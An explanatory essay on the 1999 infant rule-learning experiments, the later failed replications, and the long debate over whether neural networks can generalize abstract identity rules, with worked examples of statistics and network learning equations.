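# How much weight developmental psychology findings deserve in debates about AI generalization

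## What is abstract generalization, and how is it tested in infants and in neural networks?

Abstract generalization means applying a learned relation to new items, which need not resemble the ones it was learned from. In a simple case from infant research, a learner hears a stream of three-syllable sequences such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na", and then hears "wo fe fe" and "wo fe wo", whose syllables were not in the stream. If the learner treats "wo fe fe" as more of the same and "wo fe wo" as something different, it has learned the pattern in a form that does not depend on particular syllables.

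In 1999, the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants succeed at this task after two minutes of listening, and that a common type of artificial neural network fails at it. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, count more than a thousand citations of the finding and list seven textbooks that repeat it. The finding also became evidence in a wider argument about what neural networks can learn, which now extends to the networks behind current AI systems.

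### Rules, variables and counting

The sequences "ga ti ti" and "li na na" share the pattern ABB, in which one syllable is followed by a different syllable twice. ABB is an identity rule, a pattern defined by which positions hold the same item, whatever the items are. The other relevant identity rules are ABA ("ga ti ga") and AAB ("ga ga ti").

Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, write these rules with variables, which are placeholders that can hold any item. If X, Y and Z stand for the first, second and third syllables, ABB requires that Y equals Z, ABA that X equals Z, and AAB that X equals Y. To check "wo fe fe" against ABB, a learner puts "wo" in X and "fe" in both Y and Z, then compares Y with Z. The procedure never refers to particular syllables such as "ga" or "ti", so it works just as well on syllables the learner has never heard.

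Another way to learn from speech is to count how often one syllable follows another. Suppose a stream consists of "ga ti ti", "ga na na", "ga gi gi" and "ga la la", equally often. After "ga", the next syllable is "ti" one time in four, and after the first "ti", it is always "ti". Psychologists call these figures transitional probabilities and the ability to track them statistical learning. Infants seem to use it to find units such as words in continuous speech. But it doesn't help with new syllables. Neither "wo" nor "fe" occurred in the stream, so every transition in both "wo fe fe" and "wo fe wo" has a probability of zero.

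Some generalizations fall between counting and a rule over variables. The philosopher Robert Hadley, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, distinguished recognizing new sequences of familiar words from the harder task of recognizing "Mary loves John" when "Mary" has never appeared as the subject of a sentence. The syllable task is harder in one respect because the syllables themselves are new, but new syllables can still share features with old ones. In both "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo", the consonants run voiced, unvoiced, voiced (the vocal cords vibrate for "g" but not for "t"). If the test doesn't control for voicing, a learner could pass by tracking that pattern without noticing that a syllable had repeated.

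Alhama and Zuidema point out that the phrase "rule learning" can mislead. Many researchers use it for a behaviour, success on new items, while others use it for the theory that learners succeed by storing an explicit algebraic rule. An experiment can establish the behaviour without showing whether the theory is true.

### Minds as symbol systems, minds as networks

The syllable task drew so much attention because it bore on an older dispute. On the classical view, the mind works like a digital computer, building structured expressions out of symbols and transforming them by rules. Connectionists model the mind as a neural network, in which knowledge lies in the strengths of connections between simple units. The best-known attack on connectionism is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They started from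 a property they called systematicity. Native speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had memorized English from a phrase book might know only one of the two sentences. They argued that this is expected if the mind assembles both thoughts from the same parts, but unexplained if thoughts have no parts. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level that psychology describes, though a symbol system might still run on one.

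Retellings often omit that last concession. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) stresses that the debate was always about what explains systematic behaviour where it occurs, not whether a network can behave systematically. Critics also addressed this question. The philosopher David Chalmers objected that the argument proves too much, because it would rule out systematicity in every network, including the brain and any network that implements a symbol system. Others noted that a programmer can write a symbolic system that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John", so symbols alone do not guarantee systematicity either.

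The dispute continues. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) holds that networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality, the ability to understand new combinations of known parts. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks match people well enough on tests of this ability to undermine the old argument that the mind uses symbols, but that symbols remain useful for describing the problems minds solve. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) takes the intermediate position that trained networks implement symbol systems, but only approximately.

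### How a network learns

A neural network consists of units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function f:

activation = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)

where the a's are the activations of the sending units and the w's are the weights. If two units send 1 and 0.5 over connections with weights 0.4 and −0.2, the sum is 0.3.

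Learning means changing the weights. The modeller usually starts with random weights, feeds in an example and compares the output with the desired one. An algorithm then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If the desired output above was 1, and we ignore f, a small correction might move the weights to 0.47 and −0.165, and the same input would now give about 0.39 instead of 0.3. The size of each change depends on how active the sending unit was, so if a unit stays inactive throughout training, its outgoing weights don't change. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, and a network that has learned well also gives good outputs for inputs that were not in its training.

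The first tests of identity rules in neural networks used the simple recurrent network, a small design from 1990. It reads a sequence item by item, keeps a memory of its last internal state and predicts the next item. The modeller trains it on ABB sequences, then measures its prediction errors on ABA and ABB sequences of new syllables. Larger errors on ABA would correspond to an infant noticing the change. The modeller also chooses how to encode the syllables. A one-hot code gives each syllable its own input unit, so the syllables have no inputs in common. A code based on sound features, such as vowel height, gives similar syllables similar inputs.

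Today's language models are also neural networks, with up to trillions of weights, and they learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in vast amounts of text. They can also learn in context, continuing a pattern from a few examples in the prompt while their weights stay fixed. Differences in prior experience complicate any comparison with infants. A seven-month-old comes to the laboratory with months of exposure to speech, while a small network with random weights starts with none. A language model has been trained on trillions of words, compared with the 10 million to 100 million that Griffiths and colleagues cite as estimates for human learners.

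### How an infant gives an answer

Infants cannot follow instructions or report what they noticed, so researchers measure looking time, which is how long an infant keeps looking towards a sound or picture. In a typical experiment, the infant first hears a stream of sounds that follows one pattern. A loudspeaker then plays test sequences, some of which follow the pattern, and an observer times how long the infant looks towards each. If infants look reliably longer for one kind of sequence than for the other, they must have told the two apart.

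The method rests on habituation, in which a response weakens as something is repeated. *Novelty, attention, and challenges for developmental psychology* (2013) traces its use with infants to an early study by Robert Fantz, in which infants' attention to a repeated image fell relative to their attention to a new one. Infants show a novelty preference when they look longer at test items that break the familiar pattern, but sometimes they look longer at familiar items, which is a familiarity preference. According to an influential model by Michael Hunter and Elinor Ames, infants prefer the familiar at first and switch to the novel after enough exposure, sooner if they are older or the task is easier. *ManyBabies 5* (2023) notes that nobody had tested this model rigorously, although researchers had used it to explain results across most of infant psychology.

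Researchers therefore cannot always say in advance which way a successful infant should look. *Very young infants learn abstract rules in the visual modality* (2018), which showed three-month-olds sequences of dog pictures, did not predict a direction and accepted a preference either way as a sign of learning. This is defensible, but it leaves more room for interpretation after the fact. A null result is also ambiguous, because the infants may not have learned the pattern, or they may have learned it and found neither kind of sequence more interesting.

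McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, draw the same lesson from a decade of ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories at once. A longer look could reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and the tasks rarely distinguish between these. Larger samples make the group average more precise, but they don't settle what it means or make any single infant's measurements more consistent from day to day.

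### The statistical vocabulary

Suppose infants look at the inconsistent pattern for 8 seconds on average and at the consistent one for 7 seconds. Whether that gap is large depends on how much looking times vary. An effect size divides the gap by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. With a standard deviation of 4 seconds, the effect size is (8 − 7) / 4 = 0.25. Hedges' g is an effect size corrected for small samples; for 16 infants, the correction reduces the effect size by about 5%.

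Visser and colleagues list effect sizes (g) of 1.13, 0.76 and 1.19 for the three 1999 experiments, compared with an average of 0.25 across 91 studies of infant rule learning. If looking times follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.13 means that about 87% of looks at the inconsistent pattern last longer than the average look at the consistent one. At 0.25 the share is about 60%, and with no effect it is 50%.

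Researchers also ask whether chance could have produced the gap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if infants made no distinction, and by convention a result counts as significant when p is below 0.05. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A study in which 16 infants each hear both patterns has about 99% power to detect an effect of 1.13 standard deviations of the infants' difference scores, and about 16% power to detect an effect of 0.25. Reaching 80% power for the smaller effect takes nearly 130 infants, which few laboratories can recruit alone.

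Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do detect. With 16 infants, a gap reaches significance only if the observed effect is roughly 0.5 or more, so when the true effect is 0.25, every study that detects it reports an effect at least about twice the true size. Readers are more likely to see these exaggerated estimates because of publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null ones. Publication bias can also make a nonexistent effect look real. If twenty laboratories test an effect that does not exist, on average one of them will get a significant result by luck. If only that laboratory publishes, the literature contains one success and no failures. Researchers call this the file drawer effect because the unpublished results stay in file drawers.

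A meta-analysis pools results from many studies to estimate the average effect and how much it varies. Larger studies usually count for more. If studies of 16, 64 and 40 infants find effects of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, the plain average is 0.3, but weighting by the number of infants gives 0.2. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams, 2019) pooled 20 papers this way and added p-curve analyses, which check the distribution of significant p-values for signs of selective reporting. A meta-analysis can include only the results its authors find, so missing unpublished results can bias the average.

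Two kinds of study avoid the problem from the start. In a multi-lab replication, many laboratories run the same study to a shared plan and report all of their data together. In a registered report, a journal reviews and accepts the plan before anyone collects data, and commits to publishing the results whatever they are. ManyBabies 3 was both a multi-lab replication and a registered report. The plan by Visser and colleagues includes an abstract with "XX" in place of the number of infants and a line in capitals in place of the key findings.

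The last term is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a coin lands heads 5 times in 10. The probability of that is about 0.246 for a fair coin and 0.026 for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, so the Bayes factor is about 9 in favour of the fair coin. A Bayes factor can be positive evidence that an effect is absent, whereas a p-value above 0.05 may reflect either a missing effect or too little data. The Bayes factor depends on the rival hypothesis, and a small effect is much harder to rule out than a large one. If the rival is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the same ten tosses give a Bayes factor of only 1.2, which is almost no evidence.

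### Why it matters what networks can learn

Claims about what neural networks cannot learn affect forecasts of what AI systems will do. Griffiths and colleagues call the claim that networks cannot combine and extend what they have learned "potentially a serious critique", and it becomes more serious as people give networks more work. People who think networks cannot apply a relation to items outside their training will expect AI systems to fail in unfamiliar situations, and will probably expect broad abilities to arrive late. Those who disagree will expect abilities to transfer more widely.

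The same goes for the goals AI systems will acquire. Suppose a company trains a system never to mislead customers in e-mails. The system might develop a general aversion to deceiving people, or a habit that applies only to e-mails to customers. Which is more likely depends in part on whether networks tend to learn the abstract relation or just the training cases. The infant experiments are relevant only because they are supposed to show that seven-month-olds already have a capacity for abstraction that networks of the usual kind lack.

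## What did the 1999 infant experiments find?

Marcus, Vijayan, Bandi Rao and Vishton ran three experiments, each with 16 infants about seven months old. In each experiment, the infants heard about two minutes of syllable sequences that followed one identity rule, then 12 test trials made up of new syllables. They looked longer when the test sequences broke the rule. The researchers concluded that infants learn algebra-like rules. Most of the later dispute was about whether a difference in looking time can support that conclusion.

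### The procedure

Each infant sat on a parent's lap in a three-sided booth. The panel in front had a yellow light, and each side panel had a red light with a loudspeaker behind it. During familiarization the yellow light flashed while both loudspeakers played synthesized speech. At the start of each test trial the yellow light flashed until the infant looked at it. Then it went out and one of the red lights began to flash. Once the infant turned towards the red light, the loudspeaker behind it repeated one three-syllable sequence until the infant had looked away for two seconds or 15 seconds had passed.

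The experimenters measured the total time the infant spent looking at the red light. Because the sound stopped soon after the infant looked away, looking time also roughly measured how long the infant chose to listen. The parent and the observer who judged the infant's gaze both wore headphones playing music, so neither could hear the test sequence and be influenced by it. Psychologists call this method the head-turn preference procedure.

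In the first experiment, half of the infants heard ABA sequences and half heard ABB. Marcus and colleagues paired each of four A syllables (ga, li, ni, ta) with each of four B syllables (ti, na, gi, la) to make 16 sequences, which the infants heard three times each in random order. In the test, the infants heard "wo fe wo" and "de ko de", which follow ABA, and "wo fe fe" and "de ko ko", which follow ABB, also three times each.

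Every infant heard the same four test sequences, so the ones that were consistent for one group were inconsistent for the other. This rules out the explanation that infants just like hearing a syllable twice in a row. If that were the reason, those who had heard ABA would look longer at the inconsistent test sequences, but those who had heard ABB would look longer at the consistent ones. Marcus and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups. They had also predicted longer looks at the inconsistent sequences, following an earlier study of statistical learning in infants, so they did not choose the direction of the effect after seeing the data.

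The first six infants heard three minutes of speech instead of two. Marcus and colleagues also left out infants who became fussy before completing four test trials, and did not report how many.

### What each experiment ruled out

In the first experiment, infants looked at the inconsistent sequences for an average of 9.0 seconds and at the consistent ones for 6.3 seconds. Of the 16 infants, 15 looked longer at the inconsistent sequences. Counting transitions between syllables could not produce this difference, because all the test syllables were new.

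Infants in the first experiment could have used voicing to tell the test sequences apart, because three of the ABA familiarization sequences ("ga ti ga", "li ti li" and "ni ti ni") have the same voiced, unvoiced, voiced pattern as both ABA test sequences. The second experiment therefore used only voiced consonants in familiarization, in sequences such as "le di le" and "wi je wi", while the test syllables (ba, po, ko, ga) differed in voicing. Tracking voicing could not help the infants, since they had not heard voiced and unvoiced consonants together during familiarization. Marcus and colleagues applied the same restriction to every other phonetic feature that distinguished the test syllables. Again, 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the sequences that did not match the familiarization pattern.

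ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not, so an infant could have passed the first two experiments by noticing only whether any syllable came twice in a row. The third experiment used the same syllables as the second but compared AAB with ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition. This time all 16 infants looked longer at the inconsistent sequences.

The effect sizes in the table are the ones that Visser and colleagues took from MetaLab, an online database of infant studies.

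| Experiment | Patterns | Looking time, consistent | Looking time, inconsistent | Infants who looked longer at inconsistent | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA, ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 | 1.13 |
| 2 | ABA, ABB, with phonetic features controlled | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 | 0.76 |
| 3 | AAB, ABB, with phonetic features controlled | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 | 1.19 |

The third experiment left a smaller gap, which Marcus and colleagues acknowledged in a note. An infant who attended only to the last two syllables would hear a repetition in ABB and none in AAB. They replied that such an infant could not have succeeded in the earlier study of statistical learning. This is indirect evidence at best, since that study used slightly older infants and a different task. Marcus later gave a more direct answer in *Relations between Variables* (2003), a chapter of his book *The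 Algebraic Mind*, citing pilot data in which infants distinguished AAB from BAB, which end the same way. That comparison has the opposite weakness, because only AAB contains an immediate repetition. Still, it would be hard for an infant to pass both comparisons without noticing where the repetition falls.

### How large the effects were

These effects are very large for infant research, three to five times the average of 0.25 in the later literature on infant rule learning. In three experiments in a row, Marcus and colleagues found that at least 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the inconsistent sequences. If infants had no preference, the chance of that result in any one experiment would be about 1 in 3,900. If the true effect were 0.25 standard deviations of the infants' difference scores, about 60% of infants would look longer at the inconsistent sequences, or 9 or 10 in a group of 16,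 and the chance of 15 or more would still be only about 1 in 300.

Luck in sampling is therefore a poor explanation for the 1999 results if the true effect was of ordinary size. That makes two later findings harder to understand. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2023) found no difference in looking time among 96 infants who heard the original syllables, and Visser and colleagues later found strong evidence of no effect among 839 infants. Nobody had these results in 1999, and both sides of the dispute over rules accepted the looking times as reported.

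### From looking times to rules

Marcus and colleagues measured how long infants looked at a flashing light, and it takes several steps to infer from this that infants learn algebraic rules. Longer looks for one kind of sequence show that infants can tell the two kinds apart. If the familiarization speech determines which kind gets the longer looks, they must have learned something from it. If the test syllables are new, what they learned must apply beyond the syllables they learned it from. The argument is fairly safe up to this point, provided the looking times are sound.

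The last step, that what infants learned was a rule over variables, rests on elimination. Marcus and colleagues went through a list of simpler mechanisms and argued that each would fail at least one experiment:

- A learner that tracks transitions between syllables fails all three, and so does one that compares new sequences with stored sequences of syllables.
- A learner that stores sequences of phonetic features could pass the first experiment but not the other two.
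- A learner that counts repeated syllables could pass the first two but not the third.

Marcus and colleagues reported that a simple recurrent network failed to reproduce the infants' results. They proposed that infants extract relationships between placeholders, such as "the first item X is the same as the third item Y".

The authors proposed that infants can learn both statistical patterns and abstract rules. They left open whether the infants heard the syllables as language, and they thought these two abilities together were probably not enough for learning a language.

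In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus defines a rule as an open-ended relationship that holds for every member of a class, including members the learner has never met. Doubling is a rule because it works the same way on any number, but a table that pairs 1 with Adam and 2 with Eve is not, because it has no entry for anything else. He grants that people don't always generalize this freely. In one experiment he describes, people pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly distorted the feedback at one or two locations. The participants adjusted their pointing most at those locations and less and less further away. He writes that whether a learner generalizes freely or only to similar cases is an empirical question in each domain.

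### Could something simpler explain the looking times?

McClelland and Plaut, two prominent connectionists, argued in a 1999 comment that this argument by elimination considered too few alternatives. They agreed that infants probably have impressive powers of generalization, but they did not see how experiments of this kind could show whether infants use rules. Statistical learning can carry over to new items that share something with the old ones. The shared element can come from the way the brain encodes the sound, even if it is absent from the raw sound, and a seven-month-old has had months of listening in which to develop such an encoding.

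McClelland and Plaut first suggested that infants might have responded to an uncontrolled property of the sounds, such as loudness. Marcus and colleagues had controlled phonetic features but had not reported any check on acoustic properties. If the A syllables happened to be louder than the B syllables, an ABB sequence would run loud, soft, soft in both familiarization and test, and infants could learn that contour instead of the pattern. McClelland and Plaut added that the absolute levels would not have to match between familiarization and test, because infants might encode each syllable as louder or softer than its neighbours.

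Marcus replied that the relevant test syllables differed by less than one decibel, which infants probably could not hear. He also argued that language learners have good reason to ignore small differences in loudness, since "cat" is the same word at 62 decibels and at 63. In a follow-up, he made the middle syllable of every test sequence differ from the other two by about 2.5 decibels and also in pitch. This gave all the test sequences a similar contour, so infants could no longer use contour to tell them apart. Five of six infants still looked longer at the inconsistent sequences. This is weak evidence by itself, because infants with no preference would produce a result at least that strong about 11% of the time, and Marcus called the data preliminary. His measurement of less than one decibel is a stronger reply, but it addresses only loudness, and McClelland and Plaut had also listed other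 acoustic properties.

A more interesting explanation was that infants learn during the test itself. An infant who has heard "ga ti ga" and now hears "wo fe wo" might come to treat "wo" as a stand-in for "ga" and "fe" as a stand-in for "ti". The infant's knowledge of the old syllables would then carry over to the new ones without any abstract rule. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks*, Altmann and Dienes (1999) used a network that worked roughly this way to argue that it was premature to conclude that infants had learned rules.

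Unlike the loudness proposal, this one makes a distinctive prediction, which Marcus worked out. In his test, infants familiarized with ABA hear "wo fe wo" and then "fe wo fe" or "fe wo wo". Infants who have learned the ABA rule should find "fe wo wo" surprising, because it breaks the rule. Infants who have learned stand-ins should expect "wo" at the end, where "ga" used to be, and should be more surprised by "fe wo fe". In his published reply to Altmann and Dienes, Marcus called it an open question which result infants would show. He and Bandi Rao then ran the experiment, and the infants looked longer at "fe wo wo", as the rule predicts. This exchange came closer than any other in the dispute to settling something by experiment.

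### Does a repetition detector count as a rule?

The remaining candidate was a repetition detector. McClelland and Plaut suggested that an infant's perceptual system might automatically register whether a sound is the same as or different from others nearby. This is plausible because experiments based on habituation already assume that infants notice repetition. Such a detector would register both "de li li" and "ba po po" as "different, same", and "ba ba po" as "same, different". The new syllables would then share a pattern with the old ones, and an infant could learn by ordinary statistics that "different, same" is the usual order.

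Gervain and Werker (2013), in *Learning non-adjacent regularities at age 0;7*, pointed out that infants need to recognize only one of the two patterns when a test compares ABA with ABB. They could detect the immediate repetition in ABB and treat ABA as an arbitrary string. Other researchers had proposed that an automatic, low-level detector finds immediate repetitions. Even honeybees can recognize that two stimuli are the same, including after a delay.

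To find out whether seven-month-olds can also learn ABA, Gervain and Werker familiarized infants with either ABB or ABA, then tested them on new sequences of the same pattern and on ABC sequences, in which all three syllables differ. The 18 infants who had heard ABB looked for 7.30 seconds at the ABC sequences and 5.21 seconds at the familiar pattern. For the 22 who had heard ABA, the figures were 6.66 and 5.30 seconds. Infants who heard the same test without familiarization showed no preference, so the familiarized infants were not simply drawn to the greater variety of ABC. If this result is right, seven-month-olds can notice a repetition with another syllable in between. A detector that compared only neighbouring syllables would miss that repetition, so it would need to do something more, such as remembering the first syllable and comparing the third with it.

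Marcus argued against proposals of this kind that a repetition detector itself contains a rule. A device that reports "same" whenever two syllables match, whatever the syllables are, is carrying out an operation over variables: for all x and y, if x equals y, give one answer, and otherwise give another. Adding statistics to the device does not remove the rule, he argued. "Relocating a rule is not tantamount to eliminating it," he wrote in his reply to McClelland and Plaut. A note in the original article had already made the point that to extend repetition to new words, a learner must store one element and compare another with it, which appears to depend on an algebraic rule.

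By this point the dispute was largely about the meaning of "statistics" and "rule". Marcus complained that McClelland and Plaut used "statistics" so broadly that it covered any regularity. By their standard, he argued, even the grammatical rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase would be a statistic, because verb phrases follow noun phrases 100% of the time. Seidenberg and Elman (1999), in *Networks are not 'hidden rules'*, objected that Marcus was changing the concept of a rule to fit whatever successful networks did. They took rules to be things that operate over variables and ignore incidental features of the items. Marcus answered that he counted only some networks as implementing rules, the ones that apply an open-ended relationship to arbitrary items.

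Marcus's definition is clear, and his reply about the repetition detector is correct under it. But the definition makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. If comparing two sounds for sameness is enough for an algebraic rule, then a honeybee that matches stimuli has one too, and finding such a rule in infants is little evidence about grammar. A stronger interpretation is that infants can represent variables in general and learn whatever relationship holds between them. The three experiments do not test that, because every pattern in them depends on a single relationship, sameness. An infant with a dedicated sameness detector and an infant with general machinery for variables would produce the same looking times.

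Marcus thought McClelland and Plaut were too pessimistic. He agreed that no experiment could test connectionism as a whole, since some networks use rules and others don't, but he argued that data can still distinguish between classes of model. The "fe wo fe" experiment supports him on this, since it distinguished a learner that follows a pattern from one that matches new syllables to old ones. Separating the sameness detector from the general machinery would require a test with a relationship that can't be detected by registering only "same" or "different". For example, the last syllable could always be higher in pitch than the first, with test pitches outside the range the infants had heard.

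## How did an infant study become an argument against neural networks?

Marcus had an argument against neural networks before he published the infant study. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he argued that the networks then popular in psychology cannot extend a rule to items outside their training. He mentioned the infant experiments in one sentence, as a further example of what people can do. The infant article followed in 1999. In its abstract, Marcus and colleagues wrote that infants had made a distinction that "a popular class of simple neural network models" could not make. A reader might easily remember this as "babies can learn rules and neural networks can't", which is a broader claim.

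### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. People extend identity rules to items that never appeared in learning.
2. Neural networks that have no variables, and that learn in the usual way, cannot do this.
3. Such networks therefore lack something that human minds have.
4. What they lack is probably variables, together with operations such as copying and comparing that work on whatever a variable holds.

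If the claims about people and networks are both true, the networks lack something. Inferring that they lack variables also requires that there be no better explanation.

Marcus was arguing against eliminative connectionism, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince's name for the view that the mind has no machinery for manipulating symbols. He contrasted it with implementational connectionism, which uses networks to explain how a brain could carry out operations over variables. He hoped his paper would renew interest in that approach.

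The infant article has the same limit. "The problem is not with neural networks per se," Marcus and colleagues wrote in a note. They blamed the architectures that were popular at the time, which had no explicit variables. They also pointed to a less well-known network by John Hummel and Keith Holyoak, which had variables and might form the basis of an explanation. When another modeller, Thomas Shultz, attributed to them the claim that neural networks cannot account for infant data, Marcus objected in *Relations between Variables* that they had not meant that.

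### Why a one-hot network cannot answer "wo"

Marcus tested the simple recurrent network by turning the infants' task into a prediction problem. After "ga ti", a network in the ABA group should predict "ga", and a network in the ABB group should predict "ti". He then gave the network new openings such as "wo fe", and it could not correctly predict the next syllable. He argued that changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units (the units between input and output) or the number of layers would not have helped, because the failure follows from the way the network learns.

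Suppose the network has one input unit and one output unit for each of twelve syllables: the eight from familiarization and the four new ones in the test. At each training step, the learning algorithm changes the weight into an output unit as follows:

weight change = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit

error signal = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

The learning rate is a small constant. The target is 1 for the syllable that came next and 0 for the others, and the output lies between 0 and 1. Weights into the hidden units change similarly, but with a different error signal.

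Because "wo" never occurs in training, its input unit always has an activation of 0. Each change to the weights leading out of that unit is multiplied by its activation, so those weights keep their random starting values. When "wo" appears in the test, the unit sends the hidden units an arbitrary signal.

The syllable "wo" never comes next in training, so the target for its output unit is always 0 and the unit's error signal is always negative. If the unit's output starts at 0.5, the error signal is (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a sending unit at 0.8, the weight between the two units falls by 0.05. Training repeats this until the unit's output is close to zero.

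The same thing happens to "fe". After "wo fe", the network therefore treats "wo" and "fe" as about equally unlikely, and its errors on "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe" are too similar to correspond to an infant's longer look at one of them.

Training on more ABA sequences doesn't help, because the network adjusts the weights into each output unit using only that unit's error. A network that has learned "ga ti ga" and "li na li" has adjusted the weights into "ga" and "li" separately, and neither adjustment changes the weights into "wo". Errors on every output unit do affect the weights into the hidden layer, but the network still has to learn the weights from the hidden layer to "wo" from examples of "wo". Marcus points out that a network could learn "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth.

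Training the network on other sentences that contain the new word doesn't help either. Marcus trained a simple recurrent network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and then gave it "a blicket is a". In some runs it activated words such as "rose" or "tulip", in others it activated nothing strongly, and it did not produce "blicket". Adding sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket" to the training did not change the result. They trained the network to activate "blicket" after "sniffs the", but the target for "blicket" after "is a" was still always 0.

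### What such networks can generalize

These networks do generalize in other ways, and Marcus describes the limits of that generalization using the idea of a training space. An item is inside the training space if every feature value in it occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination is new. If a network is trained on 101 and 011, the string 111 is inside the space, but 110 is outside it because no training string ended in 0.

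In one simulation, Marcus trained a network to copy ten-digit strings of 0s and 1s, using only strings that ended in 0. Given ten 1s, it returned nine 1s and a 0. This is a reasonable inference, as he says, because no output in training had ended in 1. Adults he tested informally on a shorter version copied the final 1 instead.

Neural networks can handle some new inputs. Marcus trained a simple recurrent network on "John loves Mary", "John loves Susan", and the same two sentences with Bill in place of John. Given "John blickets", with a verb it had never seen, the network activated both "Mary" and "Susan" to about 0.70, which is roughly what a person would predict. It could do this because the right answers were words it had already learned to produce in similar places. An identity rule is different because each new item requires a new answer. The right answer to "wo fe" is "wo", which the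 network never learned to produce in training.

### Do shared sound features rescue the network?

An obvious fix is to replace the one-hot code with one based on sound features such as voicing, so that what the network learned about the old syllables can carry over to "wo". This works if the new syllables differ from each other in ways the old ones did too, as in the first infant experiment.

The second and third experiments prevent a network from succeeding this way. A network that hears only voiced consonants in familiarization learns only that the next syllable is voiced. In the second experiment, that prediction fits one ABA sequence, "ba po ba", but not another, "ko ga ko". It also fits one ABB sequence, "ko ga ga", but not another, "ba po po". Voicing therefore doesn't help the network distinguish the two patterns. Marcus ran the simulation with phonetic features and reported that they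 made no difference.

This result depends on which features the modeller chooses. In a richer code, every property that separates "ba" from "po" could also vary among the training syllables, and the test sequences would then fall inside the training space. Marcus replied that the code, rather than the network, would then explain the success, and that such a code would amount to innate equipment. His point about explanation is fair, but in making it he concedes that a network with the right code could pass the test.

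He also objected that shared features make it hard to predict several possible words at once. Suppose four words have the codes 1010, 1100, 0011 and 0101. Activating the first and last together gives 1111, and so does activating the middle two, so the output doesn't show which pair the network predicted. This is a serious problem for a network that must list every noun that could come next. It matters less for the infant task, because the first two syllables of an ABA or ABB sequence determine the third.

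### Is the claim about networks more than a definition?

If each item is represented as a number, a simple network with one input unit connected to one output unit by a weight of 1 can copy any item, including ones it has never received before. Marcus accepted this but said that such a network implements a variable, with the unit as the placeholder and its activation as the current content. He classified several more complicated networks in the same way.

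Seidenberg and Elman's objection to Marcus's concept of a rule applies here too, because if every successful network counts as having variables, nothing could count against his claim. Marcus had already denied that his argument was a tautology. He claimed that the networks he studied could represent the copying rule if someone set the weights by hand, but would not learn those weights from limited examples. He also argued that anyone who offers a network as an alternative to symbols should show that it makes different predictions from a reasonable symbolic model, or that its intermediate states don't correspond to that model's steps.

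The claim about networks is strongest when the conditions of its derivation hold: some items or features did not vary in training, the learning rule adjusts each weight from local information, and the network had no earlier training on the same relation with the new items. Under these conditions the failure to generalize follows from the equations, and no infant data could overturn it. Other modellers soon changed one condition or another, and some of their networks reproduced the infants' behaviour. A test can show whether those networks generalized, but whether they contained hidden variables is a question about how to describe them.

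### Which step needs infants?

Adults plainly extend identity rules to new items, so the claim that people do this doesn't depend on infant studies. Told that "W X H" becomes "H X W" and "H K X" becomes "X K H", adults readily turn "S O C" into "C O S", and they can do the same with squiggles that are not letters. Marcus also cites a 1997 experiment by DeLosh and colleagues in which adults extended linear, exponential and quadratic functions beyond the range they had practised, while a network did not. Much of his adult evidence is informal, but his opponents did not dispute that adults can generalize in these ways.

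Some connectionists accepted that people use rules in deliberate, conscious reasoning, and denied only that rules underlie perception, language and other fast processes. They could argue that an adult who reverses "S O C" is using a skill learned through years of schooling, and that a network could still be a good model of the fast processes.

Infants are relevant to this debate because seven-month-olds have had no schooling and nobody has told them what a rule is. In a commentary published with the infant article, Pinker described the opposing view as holding that rule use emerges late, through formal education or extensive training. He concluded that the finding suggested rule formation was "not a late add-on but there from the start".

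Marcus also cited a 1993 study by Tomasello and Olguin in which children under 23 months heard a nonsense noun only as the subject of a sentence and then used it as an object. These children were well below school age too, and the study relied on what they said instead of how long they looked. It concerned a grammatical category and not an identity rule, but it still counts against the idea that only conscious reasoners go beyond the items they have heard.

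The infant study found the ability at seven months, before most children say their first words. It also suggests that learning can be very fast. The infants heard 48 sequences in about two minutes, and nobody corrected them. An early version of the simple recurrent network still made many mistakes in predicting words after five passes through 10,000 sentences. This comparison is rough because the tasks and the learners' earlier experience differ. Still, the infant result would be hard to explain if people acquired rules slowly from enormous amounts of practice.

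If the infant finding turned out to be false, the four-step argument would still hold, because adults would still generalize identity rules and the equations would still prevent a one-hot network from doing so. But the argument would lose its evidence that the ability appears early and needs little data, and with it much of the support for the idea that the ability is innate.

### From early to innate

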